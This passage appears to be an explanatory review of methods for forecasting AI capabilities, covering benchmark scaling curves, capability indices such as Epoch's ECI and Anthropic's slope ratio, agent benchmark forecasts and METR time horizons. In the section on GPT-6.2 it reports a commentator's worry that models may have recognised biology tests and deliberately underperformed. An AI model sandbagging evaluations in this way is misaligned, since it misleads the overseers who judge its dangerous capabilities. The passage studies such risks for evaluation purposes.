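To see whether the curves last, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, fitted a curve to each of the first three and checked it against models from the next period. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a curve that was far too high would have 100% of models below it and still be only 2 points off. On a better measure, which also counts how far each model is from the curve, the error was about a fifth lower than for a flat line that ignored compute.

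The researchers compared only levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so their results are evidence that the curves held for a few months at those levels, but not that they would hold at higher ones.

More new models scored above the MATH Level 5 curve than expected, and the same was true to a lesser extent on IFEval. The models released up to March 2026 also scored above the MATH Level 5 curve, mostly at high compute. In a separate analysis by size and date, the attainable MATH Level 5 score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while its attainable MMLU-Pro score rose from 15% to 52%. The 53.9% in the table is therefore probably too low for current training methods, although some of the newer models may have used more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

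The test format may explain some of the stability on the other benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that on BBH the leaderboard's software takes the answer letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. A reasoning model therefore cannot work through the puzzle first. Zhang and colleagues used the same software for the newer models, so their BBH curve could remain unchanged even if models had become much better at solving such puzzles when allowed to reason first.

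### Separating size from ability

Larger models tend to do better on almost every test, so the "general ability" inferred from a table of published scores may largely reflect size. Zhang and colleagues' data also suggest this. The first three components of their scores explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first clearly rose with compute.

Kearns argues that each existing method leaves something out. Principal component analysis has no term for measurement error, so it treats each benchmark's quirks, such as confusing instructions, as part of a model's ability. Psychologists use factor analysis, which separates the abilities that several tests measure from the error particular to each test. But standard factor analysis doesn't account for a model's size, because people have no equivalent of a parameter count.

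His *structured capabilities model* combines the two ideas:

$$f_m = w \log n_m + \varepsilon_m, \qquad x_m = L f_m + e_m$$

In the first equation, a model's abilities, f, depend on its number of parameters, n, and ε is how far those abilities are above or below what its size would suggest. In the second, the model's test scores, x, depend on those abilities and on test-specific error, e. The matrix L gives how strongly each test depends on each ability. Before fitting the equations, Kearns adjusts the scores for random guessing and transforms them to make their usual S-shaped relation with size linear.

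He applied the statistical model to the scores of 4,395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 groups of tasks within BBH. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked model size disappeared. It also predicted held-out tasks more accurately than observational scaling laws.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, reports that the average correlation between tasks in Kearns's data was 0.64 in the raw scores and 0.48 after removing the effect of model size. When models are similar in size, a forecaster can therefore infer less about one task from scores on another than the raw correlations suggest.

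This improvement may not apply fully to new AI systems. Kearns's held-out tasks came from the same benchmark as the rest, so they were probably easier to predict than an unfamiliar test would be. The method also needs parameter counts, which most developers of leading commercial models do not publish.

### Grading a forecast of agent performance

Release dates, unlike parameter counts, are public. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used them to forecast how well AI agents would perform about a year later. It fitted a straight line from release date to Elo rating, using only models that were the best available when they came out, and then an S-shaped curve from Elo rating to benchmark score. The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. A model gains points when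 it wins, and more for beating a highly rated opponent.

The researchers chose to predict a model's Elo rating from its release date, and then its benchmark score from that rating, after comparing six methods on past data for 38 models. This method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. Replacing Elo with the first principal component of the benchmark scores reduced the error to 8.2 points, but this requires a full set of benchmark results for every model, whereas Elo ratings were available for almost all of them. The comparison used the six leaderboard benchmarks, none of which tests agents, and some of the forecasts covered only two months.

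An agent's score also depends on its *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for their own scaffold and for the best public agents, both on this benchmark and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and sets the expert baseline at 1, they had only results obtained with little elicitation.

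| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, January 2026 | Best public agents, January 2026 | Later milestone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | Best agents reach 90% around March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | Best agents reach 90% around December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | Score of 1 around December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

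The 87% forecast was about 6 points too high. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) lists a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% in April 2026, about three months after the forecast date. The method was still useful, because assuming no progress beyond the 62.2% agent would have given an error of 19 points. Pimpale and colleagues had expected that any error would make the forecast too low, because their data contained few reasoning models.

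One possible reason for the overshoot is the curve's assumption that a perfect agent would score 100%. If some problems are faulty or impossible, scores will level off earlier than the curve does.

The 54% forecast is about models running in one simple scaffold, so developers' scores from stronger setups cannot confirm or refute it. Testing it would require running models from January 2026 in the original scaffold. Amin's data do not include Cybench or RE-Bench, so they cannot be used to test those forecasts. The forecast for the RE-Bench milestone would be hard to refute in any case, since its interval covers nearly eight years.

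One success on one benchmark does not show that the method works for dangerous capabilities. The Cybench forecast is the closest to a safety question, but it started from a weaker position because, as the researchers note, people had put far less effort into getting good scores on Cybench than on SWE-bench Verified.

### Whether benchmarks still move together

All these methods work only if a model's score on one benchmark helps predict its score on another. Amin's May 2026 paper examines that link for SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions. Across 34 models from ten developers, the correlation was 0.72. Adding five models from April raised it to 0.75, so the overall link showed no sign of weakening.

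SWE-bench Verified was becoming saturated. The top five coding models scored within 1.3 points of each other, but their scores on GPQA Diamond spanned 9.1 points. A forecaster who knew only their coding scores would have had little basis for ranking them in science.

Amin also reports that "coupling" between abilities falls by 59% as a series of open models grows from 13 to 30 billion parameters, but this is measured inside those models, not from the published scores of leading models.

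Zhu looked at more benchmarks and found stronger correlations. He took scores from a leaderboard in July 2026 and analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) that had results on all twelve of his benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with tools. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79.

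Zhu predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three separate factors for 81%. This small advantage reversed when he used decision trees. For most purposes, then, a single number predicts almost as well as several, which is the idea behind indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. But the eleven benchmarks always included the other three work benchmarks, so Zhu did not test whether academic scores alone can predict performance at work.

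Some of the agreement between benchmarks also comes from mixing old and new models. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so any two tests will correlate if the table covers a long enough period. In Zhu's data, the main factor closely followed release date. When he removed the effect of date, that factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out no change. This upward trend doesn't help a buyer or regulator compare two models from the same month.

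### Why predictions for individual models go wrong

Even when two benchmarks are strongly correlated, the predicted score for a single model can be far off. Amin's fitted line predicts the GPQA Diamond score as 0.513 times the SWE-bench Verified score plus 46.4, with a 95% prediction interval of plus or minus 16.2 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o1 scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, at 40.6% and 41.0%, so the line predicts about 67% on GPQA Diamond for both, but Haiku scored 41% and o1 scored 78%.

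Amin left out one developer at a time and predicted its models' scores from those of the other developers' models. The average error was 9.2 points, ranging from 6.5 for OpenAI to 12.4 for Anthropic. A relationship between scores that holds across the models in a table may therefore predict scores poorly for a developer with different priorities.

New training methods cause the same problem on a larger scale. Training a model to reason at length, as OpenAI did with o1, improves some abilities much more than others, which conflicts with Ruan and colleagues' assumption that model families differ only in efficiency. Zhang and colleagues found that models with no training beyond pretraining were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro, but well below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Forecasts based on pretraining compute should therefore be more reliable for knowledge than for skills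 that developers mostly improve after pretraining.

*Contamination* is another source of error. It occurs when a model has seen test questions during training, which can raise its score without a matching gain in ability. A contaminated score also raises the estimate of the model's general ability, and so the predicted scores for its other tests.

Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on the older MATH-500 benchmark. Models released before the competition cannot have trained on its questions. If later models had, they should do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores suggest. Among 90 models, the later ones did do slightly better, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.15), and the researchers could not rule out modest contamination. They could also have missed contamination if later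 models had seen more of the MATH-500 questions too, since that would raise the scores used for comparison.

Forecasters also see only the results that developers and leaderboards choose to publish. Kearns cites research by Singh and colleagues showing that selective reporting by commercial developers distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena. Both steps of Pimpale and colleagues' method use Chatbot Arena ratings. Developers may also hold back models that do badly in internal tests, so the published models may not be typical of what a given training recipe produces.

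Gaps in the table are common. Only 96 of the 548 configurations Zhu started with had scores on all twelve benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of what AI services cost relative to their quality, found that too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to settle whether capability has one dimension or several. Its estimates were least certain for the weakest models, which tend to have fewer published scores. The typical uncertainty for the weakest fifth was more than twice that for the strongest fifth.

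A statistical method predicts a missing score from the model's other results. This works well if the score is missing by chance. If a developer withheld it because it was surprisingly low or revealed a surprisingly dangerous ability, the prediction will be wrong when the score matters most.

Published scores also come from tests run under different conditions. Amin lists GPT-5.4 at two levels of reasoning effort, and the higher setting moved the same model's GPQA Diamond score 7.8 points relative to the fitted line. When a table mixes such settings, readers can mistake a difference in reasoning effort for a difference in ability.

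Forecasters can watch for some of these failures. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a new training recipe would put too many new models above the curve, a sign that the forecaster should refit it. But this sign appears only after developers have released the models and someone has tested them.

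## Combining benchmarks into one index and reading its trend

Zhu found that a single number per model predicts benchmark scores almost as well as several numbers do. A *capability index* gives each model one such number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains.

A benchmark cannot separate strong models once it is saturated, and a very hard one cannot separate weak models. Epoch AI notes that models now pass through the useful range in between very quickly. An index that links benchmarks of different difficulty remains useful after individual benchmarks saturate, and it can compare models released years apart even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

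Anthropic and OpenAI have each built their own index and discuss it in their system cards. Anthropic uses its index to look for a sudden speed-up in progress, which is a more demanding use than ranking models. Such a speed-up could be a sign that AI systems have begun to accelerate AI research.

### How the index works

The method comes from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it from item response theory, which exam designers use to place people and questions on one scale. They assume that the score s of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

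$$s(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Exam designers apply the formula to each question, but Ho and colleagues apply it to a model's overall score on a benchmark because developers often don't publish results for individual questions.

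The formula can compare models that share no test. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X takes only the easy one and scores 50%. Model Y takes both and scores 88% on the easy one and 50% on the hard one. Model Z takes only the hard one and scores 88%. At this slope, a score of 88% means a model is 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Y is therefore 20 points above X, the hard benchmark is 20 points harder than the easy one, and Z is 40 points above X.

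In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method needs many more overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on fewer than four benchmarks, then estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the scores. The formula does not include release dates or training compute, so it does not force newer or larger models to rank higher.

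Researchers have to choose the scale's zero point and unit, because the benchmark scores do not determine them. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves each difference C − D, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all abilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

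### Why easy benchmarks say little about strong models

To work out a model's ability from one score, we can solve the formula for C:

$$C = D + \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For a model with an ability of 155 and benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, the table gives the score the formula predicts on each benchmark and how much the estimated ability would rise if the model scored three percentage points higher.

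| Benchmark difficulty | Expected score | Rise in estimated ability from three extra points |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 7.6% | 3.7 |
| 150 | 62.2% | 1.3 |
| 130 | 92.4% | 5.3 |
| 110 | 98.9% | Impossible, since the score would exceed 100% |

A three-point change in score can come from a different prompt or a few badly written questions. On the benchmark of difficulty 150, such a change barely moves the capability estimate, but on the one of difficulty 130 it moves the estimate four times as far. If scores on the two benchmarks are equally noisy, it takes about 11 benchmarks of difficulty 130 to estimate this model's capability as precisely as one benchmark of difficulty 150 does.

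Faulty questions make this worse. If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. On the benchmark of difficulty 130, the formula would put its ability at about 159, even if its true ability were much higher.

The fitting procedure limits the damage, because changing a strong model's ability hardly affects its predicted score on an easy benchmark. The estimate of a strong model's ability therefore depends mostly on the few hard benchmarks. But most models score close to zero on a new, very difficult test, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

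### What the trend shows

Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year on the study's original scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is close to the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On Epoch AI's public scale, the rise would be very roughly 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the reference point.

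They also estimated how much of this came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. Like Ruan and colleagues, they assumed that within a model family ability rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute. The line's slope, k, is the gain from extra compute, and its height, b, is the quality of the training methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods alone would have raised ability by that amount, a little over half the total. Each year, developers therefore needed about a sixth of the compute they had needed the year before to reach the same ability, since e^(0.297/0.168) is roughly 6.

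That figure is very uncertain. Estimates based on the separate Llama families ranged from no saving to a fiftyfold saving per year. The method also assumes that new techniques help equally at every scale. It can suggest what drives the trend, but it isn't precise enough to attribute a sudden change to one cause.

#### Detecting an acceleration

If AI systems began to automate AI research, progress might speed up sharply. An index could reveal this even if no single benchmark did, since several benchmarks can saturate in quick succession just because they are similar in difficulty. To test this, Ho and colleagues simulated years of benchmark scores in which ability suddenly began to rise faster, estimated the index from those scores, and fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later line was at least twice as steep as the earlier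 one.

With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling in pace within two to three months, provided all models had sped up. But when nothing had changed, it still raised an alarm in 38% of simulations on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. If an acceleration began in 10 of 100 periods and the method caught all 10, it would also flag about 34 of the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to decide what to investigate further. Epoch AI's summary for general readers gave the detection time but left out the false alarms.

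On real data, the method found a breakpoint in April 2024. The rate of progress rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of about 1.95, just under the cut-off. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by a similar amount that year, which makes the finding more credible. Progress probably sped up because developers began training reasoning models, although the estimated breakpoint comes several months before the first of them. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models.

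### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced an internal version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Earlier system cards had used automated research tasks to rule out dangerous ability in AI research, but recent models had passed nearly all of the tasks' thresholds. Anthropic therefore needed other evidence, and drew part of it from the index's trend.

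Anthropic's policy sets a capability threshold for automated research. A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for instance by compressing two years of progress into one. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so speeding up research with more staff or computing power is not meant to trigger the threshold.

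The AECI uses the same kind of formula as Epoch AI's index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models have scores on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the two groups are weakly linked, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with the public ones.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic takes the best configuration of each Claude model, leaves out models that did not improve on the previous best, and fits two straight lines to the rest. The *slope ratio* is the slope of the later line divided by that of the earlier one. It doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary unit, because changing the unit multiplies both slopes by the same amount.

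Suppose a developer releases a model every four months, and the first four score 100, 103, 106 and 109. The fifth scores 116 instead of the expected 112. We can fit one line to the models up to the breakpoint and another to those from the breakpoint onwards, but the result depends on where the first line ends.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per month) | Later slope (points per month) | Slope ratio |
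|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Third model | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| Fourth model | 0.75 | 1.75 | 2.3 |

All three ratios come from the same four extra points in the fifth model's score. A sixth model's score would help interpret them. If it were 119, progress would have returned to its old pace after a single jump, while 123 would suggest that the pace had changed.

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, at the three models before Mythos Preview, and found that the index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast after the breakpoint as before it, depending on which one was used. Anthropic states that it doesn't know whether the faster trend will continue.

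Mythos Preview's index value is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and describes the resulting error bars as quite large. They show how much the result depends on which of Anthropic's benchmarks are included, but not how it would change with tests of abilities that Anthropic doesn't track. The company calls its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty.

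The card is somewhat inconsistent about how robust the result is. According to its method section, removing groups of benchmarks and models confirmed the "relative stability" of the ratio, but according to its conclusion, the size of the bend varied significantly under such changes. Both can be true if only the direction of the bend was stable. In that case, the ratio is reasonable evidence that progress had sped up, but poor evidence of whether it had doubled.

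#### Why Anthropic attributed the bend to people

Anthropic regards the slope ratio mainly as a way to rule out acceleration. It argues that if overall progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up. This assumes that nothing else slowed progress at the same time. If a laboratory's computing power stopped growing just as AI began to help with research, the two effects could cancel out and the trend would look unchanged.

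With Mythos Preview, though, progress had sped up, so Anthropic had to show that AI was not the cause. Its most direct evidence is that the gains it could identify came from particular advances in human research. Anthropic interviewed the people involved, who said they made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. The public cannot check this because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish, though it says it gave more detail to external reviewers.

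Anthropic also points out that any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and that the effect of Mythos Preview itself will appear only in its successors. That is correct, but it is a reason for caution as much as for reassurance, because an index cannot show that a model accelerates research until the next models exist.

Another argument draws on a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than without any AI. The geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold. Anthropic calculates that this gain less than doubles the pace of overall progress, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

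Anthropic does not publish the formula behind that estimate, but a simple version would make progress proportional to researcher productivity raised to some power. If a fortyfold gain in productivity doubles progress, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by only about 30%. This result depends heavily on the power. If it were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace. The survey figure is also uncertain because it is based on people's estimates of their own productivity.

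Some staff claimed early on that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or that the model had carried out an approach a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that this check was biased, because it examined claims of large contributions and did not look for contributions nobody had noticed.

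Together these arguments make human research the more likely explanation, but only the last two use evidence about what Mythos Preview can do. Anthropic relied most on its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement, not the index, when it decided that the model was below the threshold. The officer judged from staff's daily use of the model that it was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools and setup. Anthropic was less confident in this decision than it had been for any earlier model.

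### OpenAI's index and the self-improvement threshold

OpenAI has its own version, the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index (OECI). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on the GPT-6.2 system card, gives it a separate heading right after the card's findings on AI self-improvement.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the High level if its abilities could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. None of the three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released in July 2026 reached High in self-improvement. In November, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached that level and that GPT-6.2 Sol had not. OpenAI describes Astra as the first such model it has deployed externally, so an unreleased model may have reached the level earlier.

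For self-improvement, OpenAI lists the evaluations it used to assess the High level separately from "additional informational assessments". This separation is useful because an index can show that one model is ahead of another on most benchmarks, but not that the lead is large enough to cross a threshold defined in words. To judge that from an index, researchers would first need to establish which value corresponds to the threshold by directly testing the AI research ability of models with a range of index values.

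### From an index to a specific danger

Epoch AI lets readers convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, much as Ruan and colleagues did with their measure of general ability. In principle, an evaluator could do the same for a test of dangerous ability.

The curves fit the scores fairly well on average. Ho and colleagues compared their formula's predicted scores with the actual ones and found an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But they had used most of these scores to fit the formula, so its predictions for a new model or benchmark would probably be less accurate.

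The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its general ability and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the developers have different priorities. They also cite Greg Burnham, who found that the most important difference between models after general ability was "Claudiness", his name for strong coding combined with weaker vision and maths.

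If a model is even modestly specialised in a dangerous ability, its general index can greatly understate the danger. Epoch AI gives the example of a model with a general index of 155 that does as well on maths as a typical model with an index of 160. Suppose the same model is also 5 points better at cyberattacks than its general index suggests, and a cyberattack test has a difficulty of 165 and a steep slope of 0.3. The general index predicts a success rate of about 5%, but the model's real rate would be about 18%, nearly four times as high.

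Mythos Preview's AECI appeared to be above the earlier trend, but Anthropic did not find that every risk had risen. The model's cybersecurity capabilities had increased enough that Anthropic decided not to release it generally. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit only one of a set of Firefox bugs to run its own code, and not reliably, whereas Mythos Preview could exploit four. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, however, Anthropic considered the new model's profile "effectively similar" to that of earlier models for its overall risk assessment.

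The GPT-6.2 release was also uneven. Astra reached the High level in self-improvement, but according to Mowshowitz, scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High level and rose a little on those for the Critical level. He worries that the models may have recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, in which case the biology scores would also be misleading.

Two releases are too few to establish how closely dangerous abilities follow general ones, but they do show that readers can't tell from a rise in the index which danger has increased. Epoch AI's own practice supports this, since it publishes a separate cybersecurity index that includes many cyber benchmarks that are not in the general one.

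A low index value is somewhat more informative. A model that does badly on almost everything is unlikely to carry out a long attack that requires planning, programming and persistence. This does not apply to highly specialised models, which Epoch AI warns may get low index values despite being very capable within their domain.

### Objections to a single number

The scale has no natural unit, so an index value of 155 means nothing by itself. Epoch AI acknowledges this but argues that differences between models are meaningful. For example, many people can relate to the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 from experience. Ho and colleagues also found that abilities correlate closely with METR's time horizons, which express progress in hours of human work. Some uses of the index, such as calculating the slope ratio, don't need a unit.

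This reply is convincing for rankings, but less so for changes in pace. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The two intervals are equal only because the formula assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could stretch one end of the scale and make a straight trend appear to bend. This matters most near the top of the scale, where few benchmarks are hard enough to be used to check the spacing.

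The objection that one number hides specialised ability is harder to answer. Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model, but defend theirs as simple and a good predictor of most scores. They suggest extending the method to several abilities. Epoch AI already publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity, each of which requires results on at least two benchmarks in the field. These indices help, but only for abilities that have benchmarks and on which models have been tested.

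The choice of benchmarks can also distort the general index. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards maths and reasoning. Splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entering both makes it count roughly twice, without adding any new evidence. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects independent results to limit the effect of selective publication, but it says there is some evidence that developers of openly downloadable models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind the best closed ones.

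An index can also hide changes in evaluation coverage. Epoch AI needs only four benchmark results to calculate a value, and the statistical method works with any combination of tests. A developer could therefore drop all its cybersecurity tests between two releases and still report an index value for both models. The new value would have wider error bars but otherwise look the same, and a reader would have to check the list of underlying tests to learn that nobody had tested the new model's cyber skills.

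## Extrapolating over time when the tests no longer reach the model

A forecast of METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than a forecast of a capability index because the horizon is expressed in hours of human work. Evaluators now also use the horizon's trend to judge models that are too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

### From task results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them automatically. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for quality.

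METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here t is the time a human needs, p is the agent's predicted chance of success, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.77. The curve therefore predicts success rates of 67% on two-hour tasks, 41% on eight-hour tasks and 16% on 40-hour tasks.

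These rates are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithms. This assumes exponential growth:

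$$h(d) = h_0 \cdot 2^{d/T}$$

The starting horizon is h₀, d is the number of days since then, and T is the doubling time.

### How much the choice of trend matters

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a larger set of 228 tasks, with a horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. (It corrected a calculation error in March, and the figure is now slightly lower.) The doubling time depends on which models the trend includes. Starting from 320 minutes in November 2025, the three doubling times that METR reported give very different forecasts:

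| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for early September 2026 | Forecast for late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 15 hours | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 48 hours | 92 hours |

The extrapolation also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give a time horizon of 54 hours after a year instead of 92. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the trend line became steeper.

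In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) checked a forecast she made in January, before joining METR. The long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. All three trends in the table imply only 7 to 10 hours for February. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this estimate alone could not show which trend was right.

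METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. When Astra came out in September, the fastest trend implied a horizon of 48 hours and the slowest implied 15. A 40-hour work week is much closer to 48. The figure is rounded and second-hand, and METR's last change of tasks also shifted the estimates, so it is too imprecise to distinguish a doubling time of 89 days from one of 110. It is still good evidence that the long-run trend was too slow.

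### Exponential growth or a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

In this formula γ is the horizon's ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve has reached half its ceiling. The fit put that point at 6 June 2025, so horizons could at most double from their level on that date. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. The ceiling was therefore between three and four hours.

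Models soon exceeded the curve's ceiling. In December 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out the curve. For Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the uncertainty interval was above the ceiling. A horizon near a work week would be about ten times the ceiling.

The curve had fitted past data very well, with an average squared error about a twelfth of that of METR's exponential. But the researchers had chosen the curve that minimised this error, which depends mostly on the few longest horizons. METR fits the logarithms of the horizons, so going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. The researchers acknowledge that this difference makes the comparison unfair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential,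 so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the horizon depends on base ability multiplied by a gain from reasoning, and each factor follows its own S-curve. In that model, the reasoning curve reaches its inflection point in June 2026, after which the gain from reasoning can at most double. The model's projections agreed with METR's exponential until about July. The reports on Astra show no sign of a plateau, but only a few months have passed since then.

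The researchers had said they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They also argued that exponential growth continues only if developers keep making breakthroughs as important as reasoning. Results from later models show that the simple S-curve was far too low and that METR's seven-month doubling time was too long, but they do not refute the argument about breakthroughs.

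### What an hour on METR's scale means

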